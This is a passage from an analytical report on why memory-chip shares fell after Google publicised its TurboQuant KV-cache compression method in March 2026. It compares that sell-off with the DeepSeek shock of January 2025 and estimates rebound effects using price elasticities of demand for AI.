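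There was other news about these companies on 25 March besides TurboQuant. SK Hynix said that day that it had filed confidentially for a US listing, which would give American investors an alternative to Micron shares. Micron offered to buy back part of a group of notes worth $5.4 billion. Malik (2026), in *MU Stock Selloff Intensifies After Google’s TurboQuant Rollout, Debt Buyback*, lists both as possible pressures on Micron, though a bond purchase seems a weak reason to sell shares. Sandisk also disclosed that week that it was paying $1 billion for 3.9% of Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, according to Particle's *Google’s TurboQuant Shakes Memory Stocks as Wall Street Counters Fears*.

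The war between the United States and Iran was also affecting markets. Oil was rising, and investors feared inflation and had become warier of expensive shares. Seoul's worst day, Monday 23 March, came before Google's announcement. The KOSPI, the main Korean share index, fell 6.49% that day, when foreign investors sold about 4.1 trillion won more in shares than they bought, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls Below 5,500 on Heavy Foreign and Institutional Selling* (2026). On the 26th, after the announcement, the index fell 3.22% and foreigners' net sales were about 3 trillion won, Financial News (2026) reported. It was the sixth session in a row of heavy foreign selling. The Korea Exchange blamed both the Middle East and worries about the chip cycle, according to DigitalToday, which also reported that Iran had rejected a negotiating proposal and that Washington was sending about 3,000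 more troops.

The war alone would not explain why SK Hynix fell almost twice as much as the index on the 26th. The gap between SK Hynix and the rest of the market was even larger, because SK Hynix and Samsung are among the largest companies in the index and their losses pulled it down.

Chip shares of nearly every kind fell in New York that day. The semiconductor index lost 4.79% and Nvidia lost 4.16%. Neither AMD nor Intel is a memory maker, but AMD lost 7.49%, more than Micron, and Intel lost 6.53%. Some investors may have sold shares in processor makers because of TurboQuant too, since a processor that can hold more caches can serve more users. But TurboQuant threatens processor makers much less directly than memory makers, and it would be odd for it to hurt AMD more than Micron. A cause common to the whole chip industry, such as the war or high valuations, fits Thursday's figures better.

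TurboQuant may account for roughly 5 to 6 percentage points of Micron's 30% fall. This estimate adds all of Wednesday's 3.4% drop to the two percentage points by which Micron did worse than the chip index on Thursday. It could be too high, since there was other news on Wednesday, or too low, since the post may also have pulled down other chip shares and therefore the index.

Kioxia's fall is even harder to attribute. Its two largest shareholders, the private equity firm Bain Capital and the Japanese company Toshiba, were selling. Their latest disclosures showed Bain's stake down from 29.13% to 27.42% and Toshiba's down from 20.85% to 19.61%. The filings came out between 16:01 and 16:13 on 25 March, after the Tokyo close, according to ufocatch, a site that lists Japanese shareholding reports. Memory shares fell in New York that night, so Japanese investors got both pieces of news before the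 next day's opening, and Kioxia's closing price doesn't show how much each contributed. Japanese market reports put the stake sales first, while Bloomberg put TurboQuant first. Toshiba disclosed another sale after the close on the 26th, just before Kioxia's plunge on Friday morning.

Ben Barringer, head of technology research at the British wealth manager Quilter Cheviot, said investors were taking profits in a sector that had risen a long way. He said in Benzinga's *Micron Stock's Rally Looked Unstoppable* (2026) that TurboQuant had added to the pressure on the shares but was evolutionary and did not change the long-term outlook for demand. The price history makes profit-taking plausible, since investors with large gains need little reason to sell. Kioxia had gained about 700% since late August, and Micron was still up 34% for the year after five days of losses.

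Still, profit-taking could explain almost any fall from a high price. It accounts for why the shares were vulnerable, but not for why memory shares in particular dropped on the 25th. TurboQuant probably explains why the drop came when it did, and the earlier gains made it larger.

### Why old research could move prices

The algorithm had been public for eleven months, so the post should not have moved share prices if they already reflected all public information. In a note quoted by Benzinga, Vivek Arya, a chip analyst at Bank of America, said that similar compression methods had been around since 2024–25, that Nvidia alone had published four in the past year, and that none had changed how much hardware companies bought.

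But few investors read papers on vector quantization. The post came from Google, one of the world's largest buyers of memory, and gave two easily repeated figures: six times less memory and eight times the speed. Investors were reacting partly to old information and partly to a claim that was stronger than the paper's and that later tests did not support.

When the paper appeared in April 2025, there was no memory shortage that an algorithm could end. By March 2026, a memory maker's value depended heavily on how many more years investors expected very high prices to last.

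Suppose, for example, that a company earns $10 a share in each year of shortage and $3 in a normal year, and that investors value the share by adding up ten years of profits, ignoring interest. With three years of shortage the total is $51. With two it is $44, or 14% less. If investors then hear news that makes them see a one-in-four chance of the shortage ending a year early, the share should lose a quarter of that difference, or about 3.4%, which happens to be what Micron lost on 25 March. The price can fall that much without anyone cancelling an order or even believing that TurboQuant will probably succeed.

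Traders also try to anticipate each other. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, compared TurboQuant to DeepSeek almost at once. Anyone who remembered how shares had dropped after DeepSeek's release could expect others to sell and decide to sell first, whatever they thought of the algorithm.

A closing price combines all these motives, so it doesn't show whether investors sold because they forecast lower memory demand or because they expected others to panic. Neither motive measures how much memory data centres will buy. The rebound also has more than one possible explanation. Micron rose by nearly 5% on 31 March and further on 1 April, as analysts called the fears exaggerated and hopes grew that the Iran war was ending. If the war helped to push the shares down, its expected end would have lifted them whether or not the analysts were right about TurboQuant.

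Those analysts also had existing recommendations to defend. Of the 43 who covered Micron, 38 recommended buying it, according to Malik, and Arya had a target price of $500. Andrew Rocha of Wells Fargo, who took the fears more seriously than most, wrote that TurboQuant was "directly attacking the cost curve" and that, if the industry adopted it widely, people would soon ask how much memory the industry needed. But Rocha added that wide adoption had not happened yet, and Wells Fargo thought that cheaper AI might raise demand.

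### HBM or flash

Jake Silverman of Bloomberg Intelligence argued that TurboQuant would probably not hurt demand for HBM or Micron's DRAM, because a model's weights have to be in the memory beside the processor, but expected a larger long-term effect on NAND flash. Tiffany Yeh of Morgan Stanley also thought that TurboQuant would not weaken demand for core memory such as HBM. Wallstreetcn, which quotes both, added that companies buy much of their HBM for training models, while TurboQuant saves memory only in inference.

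On this view, Sandisk was in the worst position, because nearly all its revenue comes from flash. A trader quoted by Malik put flash at about 21% of Micron's revenue.

InvestorPlace's *What TurboQuant Actually Means for AI Memory Stocks* took almost the opposite view, arguing that any loss of demand would hit Micron and SK Hynix because the KV cache sits in HBM and DRAM. It called selling Sandisk, which makes flash, or Seagate, which makes hard disks, "analytically indefensible". InvestorPlace is an investment newsletter that was urging readers to buy memory shares, and the article wrongly dates the DeepSeek shock to 2026. Its technical point still deserves an answer, because the cache of a conversation in progress does sit in HBM and DRAM.

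Both sides speak of the cache as if it stayed in one place. In a large service it can move.

### How a cache moves from HBM to flash

The cache has to stay in HBM while the model generates an answer. It then sits idle until the user writes again, which may be ten seconds later or never.

The operator can delete the idle cache and recompute it if the user returns. The operator can also leave the cache in HBM, where it takes space from users who are waiting for answers, or copy it to the server's DRAM. When DRAM fills up, the software can move caches that have been idle for a long time to SSDs. If the user comes back, the software copies the cache back into HBM and the processor continues from where it stopped.

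The speeds of the three kinds of memory explain this order. The 128,000-token conversation in the earlier Llama-3-70B example has a 42 GB cache. With Ma and Patterson's figures for a single unit of each kind, and leaving capacity aside, reading it once would take:

| | Full 42 GB cache | Same cache at 3 bits (8 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 0.03 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| DDR5 module | 0.8 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
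| Flash card | 10.5 seconds | 2 seconds |

Real servers use many units in parallel, so the times are shorter, but the order is the same. A model that had to read its cache from flash for every token would take ten seconds to write each one, a syllable or two. Reading the cache from flash once, when a user returns after a break, causes only one delay. Flash is therefore too slow for caches in active use but practical for idle ones, and storing idle caches this way was still new in March 2026.

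### Testing the two arguments

Silverman's point about weights is true, but it applies to only part of the HBM. In the earlier example of ten users with long conversations, uncompressed caches took up three quarters of the memory, and all of that could be compressed. Silverman's conclusion is much safer for short conversations, where the weights take up most of the memory. But investors had been counting on longer conversations to drive demand, and in those the cache takes up more memory than the weights.

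The training argument is similarly limited because it applies only to the HBM that companies buy for training. Demand for the HBM they buy for inference could still fall. Benzinga calls training the largest single source of HBM purchases but does not give its share.

A better argument that flash would suffer first is that it stores only the caches that don't fit in HBM and DRAM. If an operator has 600 terabytes of caches, HBM might hold 100, DRAM 200 and flash SSDs the remaining 300. Halving the size of every cache would reduce the total to 300 terabytes, which fits entirely in HBM and DRAM. The operator would then need no flash for caches, while its HBM and DRAM would stay full.

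The way the chips are bought also suggests that a drop in memory needs would affect SSDs sooner than HBM. HBM comes attached to an AI processor in a fixed amount, so an operator can't order less of it for machines it already has. The makers had also sold all their HBM for 2026, according to analysts cited by Malik. SSDs are separate parts, so a buyer can cut the next order. Demand for HBM would be affected later, when operators decide how many processors to buy and chip designers decide how much memory to put beside each one.

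The overflow example assumes that the operator keeps the same old conversations, but the operator may prefer to keep twice as many. Wang and colleagues estimated that efficient reuse could take up to four times as much memory for old caches, which suggests that many operators were deleting caches they wanted to keep. With compression, those operators would store more conversations on the same SSDs.

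Smaller caches also make flash more useful because they load faster. A user who would not wait ten seconds for an old conversation to load might well wait two, so an operator could store caches on SSDs instead of keeping them in DRAM or recomputing them. Compression reduces the flash that each cache needs but gives operators a reason to store more caches in flash. Which effect is larger depends on how often users return to old conversations, and none of the analysts quoted that week offered a figure.

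InvestorPlace was therefore wrong that selling a flash maker made no sense. TurboQuant could affect demand for flash through the caches stored on it, a use to which Nvidia and Micron had both recently drawn attention. But data-centre flash also stores documents, training data and the models themselves, and an 11% fall in one day would be a lot for the possible loss of one new use, even a promising one. InvestorPlace's argument is stronger for hard disks, which are slower than flash and are not used in the system described above. Western Digital nevertheless lost 7.7% on the 26th, more than Micron, so investors seem to have sold shares in data-storage companies regardless of the technology they made.

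Google's post also proposed using TurboQuant for vector search, in which software finds related documents or pictures by comparing long lists of numbers. Services often keep these lists in server DRAM or on SSDs, so compressing them would save ordinary DRAM and flash but little HBM.

Kim Rokho of Hana Securities suggested that compression might even help HBM makers, because customers might pay for HBM with circuits that decompress the data inside the memory. These circuits would address a real weakness, since decompression slowed TurboQuant down in the vLLM study. The idea is speculative, though, and FP8 avoids most of the problem without new hardware.

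Different kinds of memory chip share factories, so a fall in demand for one is less likely to leave the others unaffected. If customers ordered less HBM, makers could use the spare wafers for ordinary DRAM. Once DRAM became plentiful, they would have less reason to take cleanroom space from NAND, so flash supply could grow too. A lasting fall in HBM orders would eventually lower the prices Sandisk and Kioxia get for their flash, even if nobody stored caches on SSDs.

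The share prices do not show a clear split either. Sandisk fell further than Micron on 26 March, but in Asia that day SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker, fell slightly further than Kioxia. On 30 March Micron fell further than Sandisk. Based on prices in Benzinga and Financial News, Sandisk ended the month about 5% below its 24 March close, and Micron about 15% below. The idea that investors were punishing flash makers and sparing HBM makers fitted trading in New York on 26 March and in Asia on the morning of 27 March, when Wallstreetcn reported it.

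## Why TurboQuant was called Google's DeepSeek, and how well the comparison holds

Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare called TurboQuant "Google's DeepSeek" in a post on X on 25 March 2026, the day after Google's announcement. He meant the comparison as praise. According to Quartz, Prince added that the industry could still do much more to improve "speed, memory usage, power consumption, and multi-tenant utilization" in AI inference. Multi-tenant utilization means many customers sharing the same machines. Cloudflare runs AI models for its customers, so cheaper inference helps its business.

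CNBC and other outlets repeated the phrase in their reports on falling memory shares, where it sounded like a warning. An engineer might remember DeepSeek as a company that did a lot with few chips, but investors remembered the day Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value. Outlook Respawn credited Prince with saying that the sell-off echoed the market's reaction to DeepSeek, but his post contains no such remark.

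Some coverage also made the two events look more alike than they were. Schussler wrote in the Bloomberg article *Google breakthrough spurs chip selloff despite analyst doubt* that TurboQuant would reduce the overall cost of training AI. DeepSeek had become famous for cheap training, but TurboQuant only saves memory when a trained model is running.

### The shock of January 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also runs a quantitative investment fund. In late December 2024 it released V3, a general language model. In January 2025 it released R1, which is built on V3 and reasons at length before it answers. Anyone could download both models. DeepSeek said R1 was as good as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

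The number that alarmed investors came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gives the cost of training V3 as a simple product:

2,788,000 processor-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The processors were H800s, a cut-down version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China. The $2 is an assumed rental price. According to the report, the total covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used. The $5.6 million is roughly what it would cost someone who already knew exactly how to train V3 to do it once.

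Much of the press treated the figure as DeepSeek's whole budget. *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win* (Rogelberg, 2025) compared a "$5.6 million budget" with the $100 million that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-4. The figure was also for V3, while the excitement was mostly about R1. DeepSeek did not publish R1's own training cost until September 2025. It was $294,000 on top of the cost of V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes runs of about 198 and 80 hours on 512 H800s, plus 5,000 processor-hours to prepare data, which comes to about $294,000 at $2 per processor-hour.

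The V3 figure is narrow but probably accurate for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model of this kind needs about 2.5 million processor-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concludes that DeepSeek's model followed the usual relationship between size, data and cost. A large part of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

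On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history and more than twice the previous record, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, fell 17%, and Oracle, which builds data centres, fell 14%. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell only 1.5%. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote that DeepSeek could disrupt a business model that relied on high-end chips, huge amounts of computing and the energy to run them. If a company with restricted chips could train a competitive model for a few million dollars, perhaps American companies had been spending far too much.

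Others told investors to buy. Analysts at the broker Cantor expected such progress to leave the industry "wanting more compute, not less", NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported. Nvidia called DeepSeek's model an excellent advance and said inference still needed large numbers of its processors.

Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, made the best-known reply the same day. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, referring to the 1865 observation that more efficient steam engines had led England to burn more coal. "As AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket." Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America's software analysts made the same argument in a note the next day.

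Nadella predicted that use of AI would grow, and that could have happened even if Nvidia sold fewer chips. If people used AI four times as much and each use took a tenth of the computing, the industry would need 60% less computing. That would have suited Microsoft, which buys processors and sells AI services. But Nvidia's investors needed use to grow faster than the computing per use shrank.

### Sales and spending after the shock

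Nvidia's financial year ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the crash. Its revenue was $130.5 billion that year (Nvidia, 2025) and $215.9 billion the next, an increase of 65% (Nvidia, 2026). Growth then accelerated, and revenue in the latest quarter was almost three times that of the last quarter before the crash.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Of which data centres | Revenue growth over a year |
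|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2025 | $39.3 billion | $35.6 billion | 78% |
| 25 January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $62.3 billion | 73% |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 103% |

The companies that buy the chips also kept raising their spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. That quarter's spending equals 84% of their total for all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. Three days before the crash, Meta announced plans to spend up to $65 billion in 2025. Its forecast for 2026 is $135–145 billion.

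These totals also include buildings and power equipment, and they rise when chips become more expensive. Memory prices climbed steeply from late 2025, so the number of machines these companies bought grew more slowly than their spending. Still, investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they expected spending on AI processors to peak soon were wrong.

### The two events compared

| | DeepSeek, January 2025 | TurboQuant, March 2026 |
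|---|---|---|
| What became cheaper | Training a model, and also running it | Storing the KV cache during inference |
| Hardware in doubt | AI processors | Memory chips |
| What came out | Two usable models and an app | A blog post about a published method |
| Who was behind it | A new Chinese rival | An established American company |
| How long the key claim had been public | One month | Eleven months |
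| Fall in the most affected large share | Nvidia, 17% in one day | Micron, about 10% in two days |

After DeepSeek, Nvidia's defenders could say that even if training became cheap, inference would still need many chips. TurboQuant makes inference cheaper, so they could not use that answer again. In March 2026 analysts argued instead that training would still need plenty of HBM. Both answers are true within limits, but the second is weaker in the long run because a smaller cache saves memory in every conversation for as long as people use the model, while a cheaper training run saves money once per model.

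DeepSeek and TurboQuant also reduce the need for different hardware. DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but not memory for the weights, because different tokens use different parts of the model and all 671 billion parameters have to be ready. At one byte each, the weights take up 671 GB, nearly five times as much as Llama-3-70B's 140 GB, although V3 does only about half as much arithmetic per token. An operator that switched from a model like Llama to V3 would need less computing power but more memory for the weights, though V3 also keeps a smaller KV cache. TurboQuant saves memory and, in the vLLM tests, gave the processor extra work. Even if DeepSeek did raise demand for processors, we could not infer from that how using less memory per conversation affects demand for memory.

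DeepSeek released a model people could use immediately. By September 2025, R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and anyone who doubted the company's claims about quality could try the app. With TurboQuant, Google published a method, which Quartz described in March as a laboratory development that hardly anyone had deployed. DeepSeek's release was therefore better evidence than TurboQuant that a change had already happened.

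Investors cared a good deal that DeepSeek was Chinese and little known. The investor Marc Andreessen called its release "AI's Sputnik moment". The United States had been limiting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. If a Chinese company could catch up despite the restrictions, American companies might not gain a lasting lead from their spending. TurboQuant did not raise this fear, because Google was already among the leading AI companies. Shawn Kim, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, considered the method good news for cloud providers.

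Few companies were in a better position than Google to judge what TurboQuant could do, and Google raised its spending plans. In January 2026 it expected to spend $175–185 billion on capital investment that year. By July it had raised the forecast to $195–205 billion, which it kept in October. Google would probably not have added $20 billion to its budget if it thought TurboQuant would let it buy much less hardware. However, higher memory prices may account for part of the increase, and the forecast covers only 2026, for which Google had already committed much of the money.

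The two events are most alike in that the information was already old when share prices moved. The V3 report, with its $5.6 million training cost, had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares crashed. They fell only after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's chart and people outside the field were talking about it. Similarly, memory shares moved when Google wrote about an eleven-month-old paper on its blog. But investors in January 2025 also had new information to consider, because R1 had come out only the week before.

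The reaction to DeepSeek was much larger, and its cause was clearer. Nvidia did about 15 percentage points worse than the S&P 500 on a day with one dominant piece of news. TurboQuant probably accounts for 5 or 6 points of Micron's losses, spread over two days of mixed news. The two figures are relative to different indexes, but they suggest that investors never saw TurboQuant as an event on DeepSeek's scale.

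### The argument from precedent

Many commentators told investors in March 2026 that this had happened before. According to Schussler, JPMorgan's trading desk cited the Jevons paradox, which people had also raised after DeepSeek, and saw no near-term threat to memory consumption. Webull reported that the chip expert Lennart Heim told the South China Morning Post that demand for memory and chips had kept rising despite continual efficiency gains, so the market's reaction might not last. The argument is that demand grew after an efficiency gain frightened investors in 2025, so it will grow again.

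The DeepSeek case shows that spending on AI hardware doesn't always fall soon after a big gain in efficiency. But Nvidia's results don't show that the gain helped to raise spending.

Nvidia's revenue rose after the crash, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek helped the company. Someone could just as well argue that DeepSeek hurt it, because revenue growth slowed from 114% in the year before the crash to 65% in the year after. That argument is weak too, since a company's percentage growth tends to slow as it gets bigger, and in dollars Nvidia added more in the second year (about $85 billion) than in the first (about $70 billion).

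To know how DeepSeek affected Nvidia's sales, we would need to know how much Nvidia would have sold without it. Nvidia reported sales of $215.9 billion for the year. If sales would otherwise have been $190 billion, DeepSeek added about $26 billion, but if they would have been $240 billion, DeepSeek reduced them by about $24 billion. Anyone watching the share price would have seen what looked like a recovery in either case.

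Spending was also rising for many other reasons. Some of the largest plans came before the crash. Meta announced its $65 billion the Friday before, and OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had just announced Stargate, a $100 billion venture to build data centres. In February 2026 Nvidia attributed its growth to AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own and use far more computing than a chatbot answering one question. Nvidia also put money into the industry that buys its chips. It announced an investment in Anthropic, which runs its Claude models partly on Nvidia systems, and its purchases of stakes in unlisted companies rose from $1.5 billion to $17.5 billion in a year.

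Reasoning models were another cause, and they complicate the argument because R1 was one of them. A month after the crash, Nvidia said demand for its new Blackwell processors was strong because "reasoning AI adds another scaling law", according to AIwire's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for 4th Quarter and Fiscal 2025* (2025). Developers could now improve answers by having a model compute for longer before replying, as well as by training it for longer. DeepSeek had shown how to build such a model and had released it for free. R1 was trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 on training language models this way might have drawn on R1 in some way.

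DeepSeek may well have increased demand for chips, but perhaps mostly because R1 could do more than earlier free models and needed many more tokens to do it. Its low cost also helped it spread, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. TurboQuant only lowers cost. At best, a model with a compressed cache gives the same answers as before. Operators may be able to offer longer conversations, which could attract new uses, but compression does not give the model new abilities. If capability drove demand after DeepSeek, the precedent is much less encouraging for memory makers than it seems.

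Heim's version of the argument is better because it draws on more than DeepSeek. Efficiency had improved many times during the boom without reducing sales. Some of the largest gains came from Nvidia, which said in February 2026 that its Blackwell systems had cut the cost of a token about tenfold and that the next generation, Rubin, would cut it by up to another tenfold. Nvidia's revenue kept setting records over the same period.

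But a customer has to buy Nvidia's new processors to get those savings, which gives it a reason to place an order. TurboQuant is software that an operator can run on processors it already owns, so it may let customers put off buying new ones. Many of the efficiency gains since 2023 have come from more efficient processors, and it would be wrong to count their success as evidence about more efficient software.

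All these cases also come from the same few years, when AI models were improving quickly and investors were willing to pay for more data centres, so they are not independent tests. Sales would have risen after each efficiency gain if efficiency raised demand, but also if it lowered demand slightly while everything else raised it a lot. A more convincing test would compare operators that adopted a software saving with similar operators that did not, and measure which bought more hardware afterwards.

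Some optimists gave reasons that don't depend on precedent. Ray Wang of the research firm SemiAnalysis told CNBC that removing a bottleneck makes more powerful models possible, and that those models need better hardware. That has often been true in AI, but it takes time, and the new hardware won't necessarily have more memory per processor.

Kim argued that TurboQuant would let models that now need a cloud cluster run on local hardware, so more people would use AI. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because large models usually can't run on a personal computer due to the size of their weights, which TurboQuant does not compress. In the note to clients, Kim also repeated Google's sixfold and eightfold figures as if they applied to inference as a whole.

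Andrew Jackson of the research firm Ortus Advisors gave the most solid reason to think demand would hold up. He wrote that TurboQuant might make "little difference to demand given the extreme supply constraints". A buyer who wants 100 units of memory but can get only 70 will still take all 70 if compression reduces the need to 80. This argument doesn't rely on the DeepSeek comparison or the Jevons paradox, because it doesn't require AI use to grow. But it works only while the shortage lasts, and even then it would fail if compression reduced the buyer's need to 60, which is less than the 70 available.

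## When saving memory lowers demand and when it raises it

While memory is scarce, buyers take every chip the makers can produce. Once the new factories open, TurboQuant's effect on sales will depend on how much more people use AI when each answer takes less memory. Economists have debated the same question about other resources since William Stanley Jevons raised it in 1865, and many of the analysts who defended memory shares in March 2026 cited him.

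### Jevons and the rebound effect

In the 1860s many people in Britain hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the country's coal last longer. In *The Coal Question*, the English economist William Stanley Jevons disputed this with the example of a blast furnace. If a furnace burns less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts investors, who build more furnaces. The price of iron then falls, and people buy more of it. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves. Between 1830 and 1863, Scottish ironmakers cut their coal use per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal use rose tenfold, which implies that they were making more than thirty times as much iron.

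In a passage reproduced in UNBC's *Quotes, data and comments*, Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect that using fuel economically would reduce consumption. But the Scottish figures have the same weakness as Nvidia's sales after DeepSeek, because railways and steamships needed iron in those years anyway. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) reports that Keynes later judged Jevons' argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated", but still treats the point about efficiency as a pioneering insight.

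Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. They usually express it as a percentage of the expected saving, as the University of Sussex's *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half* (2021) explains. Suppose a more efficient engine is expected to save 100 tons of coal. If people respond by burning 40 tons more than expected, the rebound is 40% and coal use still falls by 60 tons. If they burn 130 tons more, the rebound is 130% and coal use rises by 30 tons. Only the second case is the Jevons paradox, which economists also call backfire.

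Most measured rebounds are large but partial. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence on energy and concluded that rebounds across a whole economy may erode more than half of the expected savings. On that evidence, efficiency typically leaves energy use lower than it would otherwise have been, but by less than engineers expect. Rebounds across a whole economy are extremely hard to measure, and part of the review relies on computer models.

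Data centres' workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by 20–70%, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), so energy per unit of work must have fallen by 61–73%. These totals don't show how much of the extra work people requested because computing had become cheaper, so they are compatible with a small rebound or a very large one.

### The break-even condition

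For AI memory, the condition follows from a simple product:

total memory = memory per query × number of queries

If each query uses a quarter less memory, the number of queries has to rise by a third to keep total memory use the same, because 0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1. Whether lower prices can cause that rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in quantity demanded for each 1% fall in price.

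The following example is illustrative, with round numbers in place of measurements. The KV cache takes up half of the memory in use, and compression halves it. That is about the most an operator who already uses FP8 could expect from 4-bit storage. Memory per query falls by 25%. If memory accounts for half the cost of serving a query, that cost falls by 12.5%. Suppose the operator lowers its price by the same percentage. Queries then have to rise by a third in response to a 12.5% price cut, which takes an elasticity of about 2.2:

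(1 / 0.875)^2.15 ≈ 1.33

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Memory per query | Cost per query | Extra queries needed | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | −25% | −12.5% | 33% | 2.2 |
| Cache is 20% of memory | −10% | −5% | 11% | 2.1 |
| Cache is 80% of memory | −40% | −20% | 67% | 2.3 |
| Cache is 80% of memory and shrinks by 80% | −64% | −32% | 178% | 2.6 |
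| Memory is 75% of cost | −25% | −18.75% | 33% | 1.4 |
| Memory is 25% of cost | −25% | −6.25% | 33% | 4.5 |

The cache's share of memory hardly changes the break-even elasticity, because a larger share means a larger memory saving, which also lowers the price more. This helps because the share varies a lot and good figures are rare. ResponseSource's *Turbo Quant Doesn't Impact DIMM Count* puts the share at 10–30% for small workloads and 60–80% or more for long contexts with many users, but it is a vendor's press release and gives no source for these ranges.

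Memory's share of the cost matters much more. As a rule of thumb, the break-even elasticity is one divided by that share, or slightly more. If memory were the whole cost, the break-even elasticity would be exactly 1, the threshold economists usually give for the Jevons paradox. Assuming that memory is half the cost is probably generous. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* puts HBM at about half or more of the cost of manufacturing an H100 and about 60% or more for Nvidia's later Blackwell processors. But operators pay Nvidia's selling price, which includes its profit, and they also pay for buildings and electricity, so memory is a smaller share of their costs. Rising memory prices increase that share.

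The example also assumes that each query takes as long as before. At the speeds in the vLLM tests, each query would take about a third longer, which would cancel the 25% saving unless the processor had been sitting idle for lack of memory. Jevons knew of this kind of trade-off in steam engines, where the more economical design cost more to buy and maintain.

### How AI use responds to price

The best estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI is 1.11, about half of what the example requires. It comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), who used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open model there at different prices, and the economists compared daily changes in each host's price with the number of tokens it processed. The standard error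 is 0.22, so the true value probably lies between 0.7 and 1.5. A simpler version of the analysis, which did not account for differences in quality between models, gave 0.55.

Even 1.11 probably overstates how much total AI use responds to price, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model. OpenRouter makes some of those switches automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They don't rule it out in the long run, because firms need time to decide what to use AI for. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, and AI use grew enormously.

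OpenRouter may also not represent the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it handles just under 1% of all AI inference. YipitData, a market-research firm, describes OpenRouter's users as likely to be price-sensitive and says the effect of price changes has varied significantly between groups of customers. If large companies respond less to price than OpenRouter's developers do, the market's elasticity is even lower.

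OpenRouter published a more dramatic result in August 2026. It had sold two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, at a discount from 27 July to 14 August. Together with OpenAI's own price cuts, this made Luna up to 90% cheaper and Terra up to 60% cheaper. Daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

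But roughly three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other companies' models. The models were also less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use would probably have grown at any price. In the six days after the discount ended and the price doubled, average daily use was 38% higher than during the discount, so something other than price was increasing it.

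The closest older evidence comes from cloud computing, where customers rent computers by the hour. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collected three studies to work out whether a new kind of Bitcoin mining would save electricity. One found an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, and the two more recent studies found lower values. The last two columns below apply each estimate to the illustrative example.

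| Estimate | Elasticity | Extra queries | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing, recent study of two pricing schemes | 0.5 | 7% | −20% |
| Cloud computing, recent study by machine type | 0.63–0.94 | 9–13% | −18% to −15% |
| AI tokens, Demirer and colleagues | 1.11 | 16% | −13% |
| Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | 17% | −12% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra discount, at face value | 1.9 | 29% | −4% |

None of these estimates is high enough for the rebound in use to offset the whole saving. With the figure from Demirer and colleagues, the rebound offsets about half of it, close to what Brockway and colleagues found for energy.

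Comparisons between models suggest that many customers care more about quality than price. Nagle and Yue found that closed models, which only their developers can license, handled 80% of tokens although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) reports that *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), also found demand only weakly sensitive to price. But these results are weak evidence about total demand, because customers who refuse to switch to a cheaper model might still use their preferred one more if its price fell.

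In *Jevons or Bust*, a16z later asked whether price is what limits AI use and answered, "seems like it, but it's a little hard to tell". The price per token on OpenRouter had dropped by about two thirds, and paid use had risen. a16z invests in AI companies, but its answer was frank, and the figures support little more than that.

### Longer contexts and larger models at the same price

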